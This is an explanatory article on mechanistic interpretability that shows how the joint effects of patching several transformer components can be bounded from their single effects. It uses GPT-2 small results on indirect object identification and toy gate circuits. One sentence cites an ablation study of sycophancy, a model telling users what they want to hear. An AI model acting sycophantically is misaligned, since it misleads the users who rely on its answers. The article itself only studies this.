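# Bounding the effects of joint interventions on multiple model components

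## Single and joint interventions on a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Its main experimental tool is the intervention, in which a researcher changes the value of an internal part while the network runs on an input and measures how the output changes. Researchers usually change one part at a time, but their conclusions often concern many parts together, for instance that a certain group carries out a task, or that switching the group off would remove a behaviour. Bounding the effect of a joint intervention means setting limits on what changing several parts together can do, given the effects of changing each one alone.

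### Components and the residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each token position has a running sum, called the residual stream, that starts with the embedding. In each layer, attention heads first work in parallel to carry information from one token position to another, and then an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, a small network of neurons) processes each position separately. Heads and MLP layers all take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the stream as the embedding plus the outputs of all previous layers. After the last layer, the model turns the stream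 at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Apart from some constant terms, its final residual stream is exactly the sum of the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. The effects of interventions are not necessarily additive, however, because changing one component can alter the effect of changing another. Each head computes its output from a stream to which all earlier layers have contributed, and several steps of the computation are nonlinear: layer normalisation, which rescales the stream; the softmax, which spreads a head's attention over the tokens; and the activation function of each MLP neuron.

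Here, a component is any part of the network that a researcher can change on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head, an MLP layer or a learned direction in activation space. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys these options and the trade-off between them. Whole layers are few and easy to test one by one, but each carries so much information that a positive result explains little. Neurons and directions are finer-grained but far more numerous.

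### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes the information in a component's activation (its value on the current input) by replacing the activation with another value. The crudest choice is zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, object that zero is arbitrary, since later components may rely on the average activation as a constant offset, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They instead used mean ablation, which inserts the component's average activation over a set of reference prompts. If those prompts are "The Colosseum is in", "The Louvre is in" and similar sentences, the average retains what they share but not the information that distinguishes the landmarks.

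Ablation can still be imprecise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a model's activations on "The Colosseum is in" carry several pieces of information, including that the sentence is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it states a location. Zeroing a component damages whichever of these it holds, so a lower score for "Rome" does not show which one mattered. Activation patching gives more control. It replaces the activation with the value the same component takes on a different input, which the researcher chooses to differ in only one respect. Patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that process the landmark, while patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" identifies those that process the language.

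*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes patching as an experiment with two prompts and three forward passes (runs of the model on an input). The model first runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. It then runs on "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". In the third pass, the model runs on the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. The model computes everything downstream of the patch as usual. If the output moves towards "Paris", the patched activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

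Patching can run in either direction between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version of it. If the Eiffel Tower prompt is the clean one, the experiment just described is denoising. The model runs on the corrupted prompt, and the researcher patches in a value from the clean run to see how much of the behaviour returns. In noising, the model runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher patches in a value from the Colosseum run to see how far the preference for "Paris" falls. Heimersheim and Nanda interpret denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. They stress that the two tests are not symmetric and can give different results for the same component when components combine like the inputs of an AND or an OR gate.

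The effect in both directions is usually measured by the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A component that raises both logits equally does not change this difference. The measure also suits the architecture, because each addition to the final residual stream adds a corresponding amount to the logit difference, apart from the effect of the last layer normalisation.

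### Single effects, joint effects and interactions

The idea of scoring a component by its effect on the output came to language models from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause acts. For example, a drug may cure a disease directly and also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator of the drug's effect. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. To measure how much of this change ran through one neuron, they kept the nurse prompt and set that neuron alone to the value it took on the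 man prompt.

The single effect of a component is the clean output minus the patched output when the researcher patches only that component. It is positive if the component supported the behaviour and negative if the component worked against it. The joint effect of a set of components is the same difference when the researcher patches the whole set in one run. For denoising, where the run starts from the corrupted prompt, the effect is the patched output minus the corrupted output, so a helpful component again has a positive effect. The terms "noising effect" and "denoising effect" avoid the ambiguity of the abbreviation NIE (natural indirect effect), which stands for the denoising quantity in one tradition of causal inference and the noising quantity in another (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*).

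For two components, the interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the two single effects. Suppose that the clean logit difference is 3 and that noising gives these outputs:

| Components patched | Output | Effect (clean minus patched) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 3 |

The single effects sum to 2, the joint effect is 3, and the interaction is +1. In symbols, with Y for the output and the patched components in brackets,

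interaction(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(none) = 2 + 2 − 0 − 3 = +1.

The interaction is also the amount by which patching B changes the effect of patching A, and vice versa. Patching A lowers the output by 1 when B is intact (from 3 to 2) but by 2 when B is already patched (from 2 to 0), so the interaction is 1. A joint effect is superadditive if it is greater than the sum of the individual effects, as it is here, and subadditive if it is smaller. If B only passed on what A supplied, patching both might leave the output at 2, because patching B would already cut off everything A contributed. The joint effect would then be 1 and the interaction −1.

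For larger sets, an interaction is the part of the joint effect that no smaller subset accounts for. If we add a component C to the example, with a single effect of 0 and no pairwise interaction with A or B, the single effects and pairwise interactions still sum to 3. If patching all three components lowers the output to −1, the joint effect is 4, and the remaining +1 is a three-way interaction that no experiment on one or two components could detect.

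Interactions also depend on the scale of measurement. For example, suppose a model chooses between only two tokens, with a clean logit difference of 3, and patching either of two components lowers that difference by 1, while patching both lowers it by 2. There is no interaction on the logit scale. But the probability of the right answer falls from 95.3% to 88.1% when either component is patched and to 73.1% when both are, so the single effects sum to 14.4 percentage points while the joint effect is 22.2. The joint effect is larger than the sum only because the conversion from logits to probabilities is nonlinear. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly warn that, in single patches, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

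### Single scores and sets of components

Researchers measure components one at a time because this takes much less computation than testing every set. With n components, a sweep takes about n patched runs for each pair of prompts, but there are 2^n possible sets. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which gives 144 single patches, 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10^43 sets. The survey by Mueller and colleagues suggests that this combinatorial explosion is why exhaustive searches have rarely extended to sets of neurons or heads. Researchers usually score each component by its single effect and keep the highest-scoring ones.

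What researchers then do with the ranking nearly always involves a set. The most common product is a circuit, a set of components that, according to its discoverers, carries out a particular behaviour. To check a circuit they ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues took the gap between the output of the full model and that of the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, used a ratio instead:

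faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated).

If the logit difference is 3 for the full model, 2.7 for the circuit alone and 0 with every component ablated, then the gap is 0.3 and the ratio is 0.9. The gap is the joint effect of ablating all the components outside the circuit. A researcher who leaves a hundred components out of a circuit because each has a small effect on its own is assuming that their joint effect is also small.

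The same reliance appears in other uses. A knockout experiment removes a group of components to test whether the model works without them. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) mentions work that edits language models based on patching results and work that changes their behaviour by ablating parts of a circuit. He also argues that one-at-a-time interventions can miss real causes. Steering, which pushes activations along learned directions to change what a model writes, raises the same issue when it uses more than one direction.

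How far single effects can support these uses depends on three questions. The first is whether the joint effect is bounded at all, or could take any value whatever the single effects are. The second is what extra assumption a bound needs, if it needs one. The simplest candidate is the no-interaction assumption, under which all interactions are zero and the joint effect equals the sum of the single effects. A weaker assumption would only limit the size of the interactions. In the example above, assuming that the interaction between A and B is at most 0.5 in either direction would have placed the joint effect between 1.5 and 2.5, and the measured value of 3 would have shown that assumption to be false. The third question is whether trained networks meet the assumption.

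### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence on trained networks comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI), in one small model, GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The subject, John, appears twice, and the indirect object, Mary, appears once. Wang and colleagues introduced the task and generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their metric was the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 on this metric and gave the indirect object the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

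One can solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to trace how the model does something close to this. They used path patching, a variant in which a patch reaches only selected later components instead of everything downstream. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups, but did not investigate the MLP layers. In the usual notation, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

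| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and supply the same signal by another route |
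| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, pick up the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to, lowering the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Move the name to the output mainly when the regular name movers are ablated |

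The task is easy to score because the right answer is a single token, and researchers still use it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) audits GPT-2 small on it, partly because there is so much earlier work to compare with. The task is also useful for studying joint effects. Vaidvanathan and colleagues observe that the IOI circuit is one of the few published circuits based on ablations of whole groups of heads as well as on single-head rankings. Later experimenters can therefore compare the interactions they measure with the circuit's groups, which were described independently.

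An IOI experiment also needs a corrupted prompt, and the choice of prompt affects the results. Wang and colleagues replaced the three name slots with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". This removes the repetition as well as the original names, so patching from it disturbs the heads that detect a duplicate. A prompt such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to" changes the names but keeps the repetition in the same place. Patching from it traces only where the model represents which names occurred. Patching the same heads from these two prompts therefore measures different single effects, and the interactions between the heads may also differ.

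## What single effects can and cannot bound

For a fixed pair of prompts and a fixed output metric, the joint effect is a function that assigns each set S of components a value e(S), which is 0 for the empty set. Intervening on each of n components separately gives n of these values and leaves 2^n − n − 1 unknown. Bounding a joint effect means using the known values to limit an unknown one. The same definitions apply to effects averaged over many prompts, because averaging preserves sums and inequalities.

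### The exact decomposition

Write I(T) for the interaction of a set T, the part of e(T) that no smaller subset accounts for. It equals an alternating sum over the subsets R of T, where |T| is the number of components in T:

I(T) = Σ over R ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · e(R).

For three components it is

I(A, B, C) = e(A, B, C) − e(A, B) − e(A, C) − e(B, C) + e(A) + e(B) + e(C).

In the earlier example with a three-way interaction, the values are 4 − 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 1. Adding the terms back up recovers the joint effect exactly:

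e(S) = (sum of the single effects in S) + (sum of I(T) over all subsets T of S with two or more components).

This is an instance of Möbius inversion, a standard result in combinatorics. We can prove it by substituting the formula for I(T) and collecting the coefficient of each e(R). The term e(R) appears once for every set T between R and S, with a plus sign if T adds an even number of components to R and a minus sign if it adds an odd number. If R lacks m components of S, the coefficient is 1 − m + m(m−1)/2 − …, which is the binomial expansion of (1 − 1)^m. This equals 0 unless m = 0, so the only remaining term is e(S).

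Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove this decomposition for noising in their Theorem 4.1. They also split each component's noising effect into its denoising effect plus an interaction between the component and its bypass, which is every route from input to output that avoids the component. The bypass runs on the clean input under noising and on the corrupted input under denoising. A single effect therefore depends on the state of the rest of the network, which accounts for any difference between the noising and denoising effects.

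The decomposition makes no assumptions about the network, so it cannot rule out any set of joint effects. It only rewrites 2^n − 1 joint effects as 2^n − 1 other numbers. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, these are 26 single effects, 325 pairwise interactions, 2,600 three-way interactions and so on, about 67 million terms in total. Bounding a joint effect requires some reason to believe that most of the interactions are zero, small or of a known sign.

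Researchers can measure some sums of interactions without measuring each interaction. The marginal effect of a component u, given a set S that the researcher has already patched, is e(S ∪ {u}) − e(S). In the decomposition, every interaction that does not involve u cancels, so this difference equals the single effect of u plus all interactions, of every order, between u and members of S. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use this to look for backups. They ablate each candidate once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set, which takes 2m + 2 evaluations for m candidates. With three heads in the chosen set, the change in a candidate's effect is the sum of seven interactions. The measurement does not separate them, and positive and negative ones can cancel.

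### Any joint effect is compatible with the same single effects

Without further assumptions, single effects put no limit on the joint effect. To see this, choose any two single effects a and b and any joint effect J. Let x_A be 1 if the researcher patches A and 0 otherwise, define x_B in the same way, and let the output be

Y = Y(none) − a·x_A − b·x_B − (J − a − b)·x_A·x_B.

Let x_A be 1 if component A is patched and 0 otherwise, and define x_B the same way for component B. Suppose patching lowers a network's output by a·x_A + b·x_B + (J − a − b)·x_A·x_B. Then patching A alone lowers the output by a, patching B alone lowers it by b, and patching both lowers it by J. The product x_A·x_B can be computed by one neuron with the common ReLU activation function, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. ReLU(x_A + x_B − 1) equals 1 when both components are patched and 0 in the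 other three cases. Setting a = b = 0 shows that even a tiny network can have single effects of zero and a joint effect of any size.

A bounded metric limits the effect of any intervention. If the output is a probability with a clean value of 0.95, no intervention can have an effect above 0.95 or below −0.05. But these limits follow from the clean output alone, and the logit difference has no such limits.

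Measuring all pairs as well does not solve the problem. Suppose that any one of k components is enough to produce a behaviour. Patching k − 1 or fewer of them has no effect, but patching all k removes the behaviour, so even testing every smaller set would not reveal the joint effect.

### AND, OR and adder gates

The simplest interactions correspond to logic gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built three of them in a toy transformer with one layer and two attention heads. They fed the model a zero input, so each head output a constant, and ablated a head by setting its output to zero. If x is the sum of the two head outputs, ReLU(x − 1) is an AND gate, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is an OR gate, and ReLU(x) is an adder. Each head outputs 1 in the AND and OR gates, and the two heads output 1 and 1.5 in the adder.

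The table gives the effects of patching A, B and both, in each direction. It also includes a chain in which B copies A and only B affects the output.

| Structure | Noising: A, B, both | Noising interaction | Denoising: A, B, both | Denoising interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0, 0, 1 | +1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| Adder | 1, 1.5, 2.5 | 0 | 1, 1.5, 2.5 | 0 |
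| Chain from A to B | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |

An AND gate is subadditive under noising, since breaking one input breaks the gate, and superadditive under denoising, since restoring only one input has no effect. For an OR gate, the reverse is true.

This reversal holds for any two components that work in parallel and together carry the whole difference between the prompts. Denoising A in the corrupted run then leaves A clean and B corrupted, the same state as noising B in the clean run. The denoising effect of A is therefore e(A, B) − e(B), and that of B is e(A, B) − e(A). Subtracting both from the joint effect e(A, B) gives e(A) + e(B) − e(A, B), which is the noising interaction with its sign reversed. The joint effect also equals the noising effect of B plus the denoising effect of A, so in this special case two single-component experiments determine it.

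The argument fails when one component feeds the other. In the chain, denoising A also repairs B, because B then receives a clean input, so both directions are subadditive. A circuit can also combine a serial structure with a gate, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising the head, the neuron or both destroys the answer, so the noising interaction is −1. Denoising the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing, while denoising the neuron restores the answer with or without the head, so the denoising interaction is 0. The sign of an interaction in one direction therefore does not determine its sign in the other.

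### Combining noising and denoising

The gates explain why different search methods find different circuits. Chen and colleagues work with edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. They argue that noising can recover all the inputs of AND gates but not of OR gates, that denoising can recover all the inputs of OR gates but not of AND gates, and that either can recover all the inputs of adders. A greedy search under noising tries deleting one edge at a time and makes the deletion permanent if the output barely changes. It finds exactly one input of a two-input OR gate, because it deletes whichever edge it tries first and the other then becomes essential. A method that scores each edge with all the others intact finds neither input.

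For the same reason, a faithful circuit can omit parts of the mechanism. One input per OR gate is enough for faithfulness. Chen and colleagues also measure completeness by how much the model's performance falls when they remove the circuit. The smallest complete circuit needs every input of each OR gate but only one input of each AND gate.

To address this, they run both noising and denoising and compare the results. They label edges that only noising finds as AND edges, edges that only denoising finds as OR edges, and edges that both find as adder edges. To check the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component and measured the change in KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another. Removing a second AND edge added little to the effect of the first. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, and removing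 two adder edges had a much larger effect than removing one.

Chen and colleagues then applied the combined approach to three search methods: greedy deletion, a gradient approximation, and learned masks that switch edges on or off. They used three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found with both directions damaged the model's performance more than removing one of equal size found by noising alone, so the combined circuits were more complete. They also varied less between random seeds. In IOI circuits of 5,000 edges, two runs differed on average by 127 fewer edges with greedy deletion and about 510 fewer with learned masks. Faithfulness clearly improved for the gradient method but was about the same as with noising alone for the other two. In the IOI circuit, the inputs of an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, which suggests that these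 heads are interchangeable, while AND gates combined heads with different functions.

The labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, many adder edges appear only in the noising circuit and are labelled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of edges, though nothing in the network requires this. Noising and denoising can also both miss a component. For example, suppose a gate is on when at least two of its three inputs are on. Noising one input leaves two on, so the gate stays on. Denoising one input in the corrupted run turns on only that input, so the gate stays off. All six single effects are zero, though the gate may control the whole behaviour.

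### Dormant backups and irrelevant components

More detailed measurements of each component do not remove the problem if they all come from the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this with an explicit construction. A primary path supplies a signal q, which is 1 when the path is intact and 0 after its removal. A backup b and an irrelevant component n both have an activation of 1. The output is

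base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w,

where w is the change in the logits that supports the behaviour. The irrelevant component n does not appear in the formula.

While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 regardless of b. The components b and n have the same activation, and both have an ablation effect of zero and a derivative of zero, so gradient-based methods cannot distinguish them either. Once the primary path is removed, the bracket equals b. Ablating the backup then has an effect of w because it supplies the entire signal, while ablating n still has no effect. The primary path also has a single effect of zero, since the backup replaces it perfectly. The primary path and the backup therefore form another OR gate, and a researcher who kept only components with large single effects would discard both.

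The proof covers only information about one component at a time, so backups might still be detectable from the weights or from how components activate together. Real backups are also rarely completely dormant. On the IOI circuit, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their ablation effect grew after the name movers were removed. This ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking from the intact model.

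### Assumptions that restore a bound

Several assumptions about interactions do give bounds. The table shows the bound under each assumption for ten components with single effects of 0.1 each, which sum to 1.0.

| Assumption | Bound on the joint effect e(S) | Ten components of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Any value |
| Additivity | Equal to the sum | 1.0 |
| Diminishing marginal effects | At most the sum | At most 1.0 |
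| Monotonicity | At least the largest single effect | At least 0.1 |
| Diminishing marginal effects and monotonicity | Between the largest single effect and the sum | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Only pairwise interactions, each at most 0.05 in size | Within 2.25 of the sum | −1.25 to 3.25 |

Additivity is the no-interaction assumption. The adder satisfies it, and one AND or OR gate is enough to violate it.

#### Diminishing marginal effects

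A set function is submodular, or has diminishing marginal effects, if adding a component to a set never has a greater effect than adding it to a subset of that set. A component's marginal effect is therefore never greater than its single effect, which is its effect when added to the empty set. If we build S one component at a time, each step adds at most that component's single effect, so e(S) is at most the sum of the single effects. AND gates and chains are submodular under noising, but OR gates are not, because the marginal effect of noising the second input rises from 0 to 1 once the first is noised.

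In trained networks, ablating two components together can also have a larger effect than the sum of their single effects. The greater-than task gives GPT-2 small a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model should favour endings above 32. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered their logit metric by 0.374 and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum.

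If the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the single effects in one group of components, the same may not hold in another group. In an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that ablating six important heads together had 17% to 24% of their summed effect. For a group of ten heads, the joint effect was 96% of the sum for one type of sycophancy and 127% to 148% for the other two. These figures are harder to interpret because they use KL divergence, which for small changes grows with the square of the change in the logits. Two identical logit shifts that add up would therefore produce four times the divergence of one, or twice the sum of their separate divergences, and two opposite shifts would cancel. Ratios far from 100% can arise on this scale even when the heads' effects on the logits do not interact.

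#### Monotonicity

The effect e is monotone if patching more components never reduces it. In that case, e(S) is at least as large as the largest single effect, because S contains each of its members. Monotonicity alone gives no upper bound, as the OR gate shows. If marginal effects also diminish, the joint effect lies between the largest single effect and the sum of the single effects. Neither bound can be improved, because an AND gate under noising reaches the lower one and an adder reaches the upper one.

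*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a counterexample built from XOR, the operation that returns 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Three components hold the bits x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the circuit combines them with XOR. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing either copy leaves the other uncancelled and makes the output wrong for some inputs, while removing both leaves the output correct. If a broken circuit has a value of 1 and a working one has a value of 0, each copy has a single effect of 1 and their joint effect is 0.

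In this example, a circuit search algorithm that tries only single removals would stop with all three components still in the circuit, although the first is sufficient by itself. Hadad and colleagues connect the guarantees of such algorithms to monotonicity, which means that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Under monotonicity, if every single removal makes a circuit unfaithful, then every larger removal does too. If some larger removal left the circuit faithful, restoring all but one of the removed components would also give a faithful circuit, which contradicts the assumption that every single removal makes it unfaithful.

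Real circuits can fail this condition too. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that noising the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered it by only 3.68. The larger set had the smaller effect on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs. Noising the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it when the circuit was already noised.

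A weaker condition, which *MinShap* (2026) calls null monotonicity, concerns only components with no effect. Under this condition, if restoring a component makes no difference to a partly ablated network, restoring it also makes no difference when more of the network is active. The corresponding condition for noising would let a researcher drop every component whose single effect is exactly zero. *MinShap* considers the assumption most plausible for modular circuits and expects it to fail under strong redundancy, nonlinear interaction or reconfiguration under ablation. It also would not cover components with small but nonzero effects, which are the usual case.

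#### Small pairwise interactions

Another approach is to allow interactions but limit their size. Suppose that only pairs of components interact and that each pairwise interaction lies between −ε and ε. A set of k components contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the joint effect differs from the sum of the single effects by at most ε·k(k − 1)/2. With k = 10 and ε = 0.05, there are 45 pairs and the error can reach 2.25, more than twice that sum.

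The sum of the single effects grows in proportion to k, while the number of pairs grows roughly with k². If each single effect is 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the possible error already equals the sum at five components. The 118 heads outside the IOI circuit form 6,903 pairs. Even if every interaction were at most 0.01 logits, the bound would allow an error of 69 logits, while the model's average logit difference on the task is about 3.6.

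The bound is tighter if interactions are sparse. If each component interacts with at most d others, there are at most k·d/2 interacting pairs, and the error is at most ε·k·d/2. With d = 5, the same 118 heads would have at most 295 interacting pairs and a maximum error of 2.95 logits. Higher-order interactions loosen the bound. If the ten components could interact in groups of every size, there would be 1,013 interaction terms instead of 45, and a limit of 0.05 on each would allow an error of about 51.

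#### The telescoping bound

One bound holds for every network, but it needs different measurements. Put the components of S in any order and patch them cumulatively. The joint effect is then the sum of the steps, because each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

e(S) = [e(1) − e(none)] + [e(1, 2) − e(1)] + … + [e(S) − e(S without the last component)].

Let m(i) be the largest absolute value of component i's marginal effect after patching any subset of the other components in S. If the components are patched one at a time, patching component i changes the total effect by at most m(i), so the absolute value of e(S) is at most m(1) + m(2) + … + m(k).

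The telescoping bound requires no assumption about interactions, but it uses each component's worst-case marginal effect. A single effect is the component's marginal effect when everything else is intact, which may not be the worst case. In an OR gate under noising, both single effects are 0 and both worst-case effects are 1. The telescoping bound of 2 covers the joint effect of 1, but the sum of the single effects is 0. If we assume submodularity, each component's marginal effect is highest when everything else is intact, so the sum of the single effects bounds the joint effect.

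Finding m(i) by experiment would take tests in 2^(k−1) contexts for each component. Measuring only the k steps of one ordering takes far fewer tests, but the last step requires e(S), the quantity the bound was supposed to replace. The telescoping bound therefore helps only when the worst-case effects can be bounded without exhaustive testing, for example by a limit on the curvature of the later computation.

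### Effects of opposite sign

All of these comparisons are harder to interpret when some components support the behaviour and others oppose it. On the IOI task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured a single effect of +1.21 logits for head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, and −1.25 for head 10.7, a negative name mover. These effects sum to −0.04, but the heads' interaction is +0.63, so noising both lowers the logit difference by about 0.60. Part of the harm that head 10.7 does depends on head 8.6, so noising head 8.6 also removes that part.

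Cancellation can also distort ratios. If two components have single effects of 1.0 and −0.9 and a joint effect of 0.3, the joint effect is three times the sum of the single effects, although the interaction is only 0.2. The terms subadditive and superadditive can mislead when effects are negative. Two components with effects of −1 each and a joint effect of −1.5 are superadditive, since −1.5 is greater than −2, yet their combined influence is weaker than their sum. Reporting the interaction in the units of the metric avoids both problems.

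Averages over prompts can hide interactions in the same way. If two heads act as an OR gate on half of the prompts and as an AND gate on the other half, their noising interactions of +1 and −1 average to zero. Their average joint effect then equals the sum of their average single effects, even though the joint effect differs from the sum on every prompt.

### Joint effects in statistical causal inference

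Statisticians face a related problem when they cannot carry out joint interventions. Hospital records, for example, may show which patients took two drugs, and separate trials may have tested each drug alone, while no trial has tested the combination. The records alone are unreliable because an unrecorded factor, such as the severity of the illness, may influence both the choice of drugs and the outcome. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf, 2025) examines when observational data and single interventions together determine the effect of a joint intervention. In general they do not, because two models can give the same results for all of these data and still give different results for the joint intervention.

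Kekić and colleagues prove that the data are sufficient if the outcome is a sum of contributions, one from each treatment. Each contribution may be nonlinear, but treatments may not modify each other's effects. The number of interventional datasets needed then grows only in proportion to the number of treatments. On synthetic data, their estimator performed about as well as models trained directly on joint interventions, and better than an estimator that used only observational data.

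They also prove a version for groups of treatments. If the outcome is additive between groups but not necessarily within them, joint experiments on each group are enough to determine the effect of all the treatments together. In the IOI circuit, seven group ablations would then determine the effect of ablating all 26 heads. The condition does not hold there, since heads 8.6 and 10.7 belong to different groups and interact strongly.

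The missing-data problem does not arise for a neural network, because a researcher can run any joint intervention and repeat it on the same prompt with everything else unchanged. Unrecorded factors do not affect the result. Measuring the joint effect of one set takes a single patched run for each prompt pair, so there is little reason to infer it from single effects. But a researcher cannot run every set, so bounds are useful for claims about many sets at once, such as the claim that no group of ten components outside a circuit can change the output by more than a given amount.

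A joint run also partly tests the assumptions behind a bound. If e(S) differs from the sum of the single effects, additivity is false for S, but if they match, interactions inside S may still be cancelling out. Suppose S contains the inputs of one AND gate and one OR gate whose outputs add. Under noising, the single effects are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the joint effect of all four inputs equals their sum, 2. Yet the two AND inputs have a joint effect of 1 although their single effects sum to 2, and the two OR inputs have a joint effect of 1 although their single effects sum to 0.

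## Bounds from the smoothness of the later computation

The telescoping bound becomes useful once we can bound a component's marginal effect in every context without testing each context separately. Smoothness can provide such a bound. If the output of the layers after the patched components changes at a bounded rate as the residual stream changes, then the sizes of the residual stream changes limit the joint effect. If that rate also varies slowly, those sizes limit how much the joint effect can differ from the sum of the single effects.

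### Curvature and interaction

Two attention heads in the same layer receive the same input, so neither head's output depends on the other's. Patching head A changes the residual stream by δ₁, its patched output minus its clean output. Patching head B changes it by δ₂, and patching both changes it by exactly δ₁ + δ₂. Let z be the clean value of the stream at all token positions after both heads have written to it, and let f be the function that the later layers compute from this value to the logit difference. The logit difference is then f(z) with no patch, f(z + δ₁) with A patched, f(z + δ₂) with B patched, and f(z + δ₁ + δ₂) with both patched. If f were linear, the effect of patching both heads would be the sum of their separate effects, so any interaction between them must come from nonlinearity in the later layers. For example, the change from A may push an MLP neuron close to its threshold,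 so that the neuron responds more strongly to the change from B.

The size of the interaction depends on the Hessian of f, written ∇²f, which is the matrix of its second derivatives. It describes how the gradient of f changes from point to point, or how curved f is. From the definition,

interaction(A, B) = [f(z + δ₁) − f(z)] − [f(z + δ₁ + δ₂) − f(z + δ₂)].

Each bracket is the change in output that δ₁ produces, first with B intact and then with B patched. Applying the fundamental theorem of calculus once along δ₁ and once along δ₂ turns the difference into a double integral, with s and t running from 0 to 1:

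interaction(A, B) = −∫∫ δ₁ᵀ ∇²f(z + sδ₁ + tδ₂) δ₂ ds dt = −δ₁ᵀ H̄ δ₂.

Here H̄ is the average Hessian over the parallelogram whose corners are the four values of the stream. The minus sign is there only because effects are clean output minus patched output. If L is the largest spectral norm of the Hessian on the parallelogram (the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector), then

|interaction(A, B)| ≤ L · ‖δ₁‖ · ‖δ₂‖.

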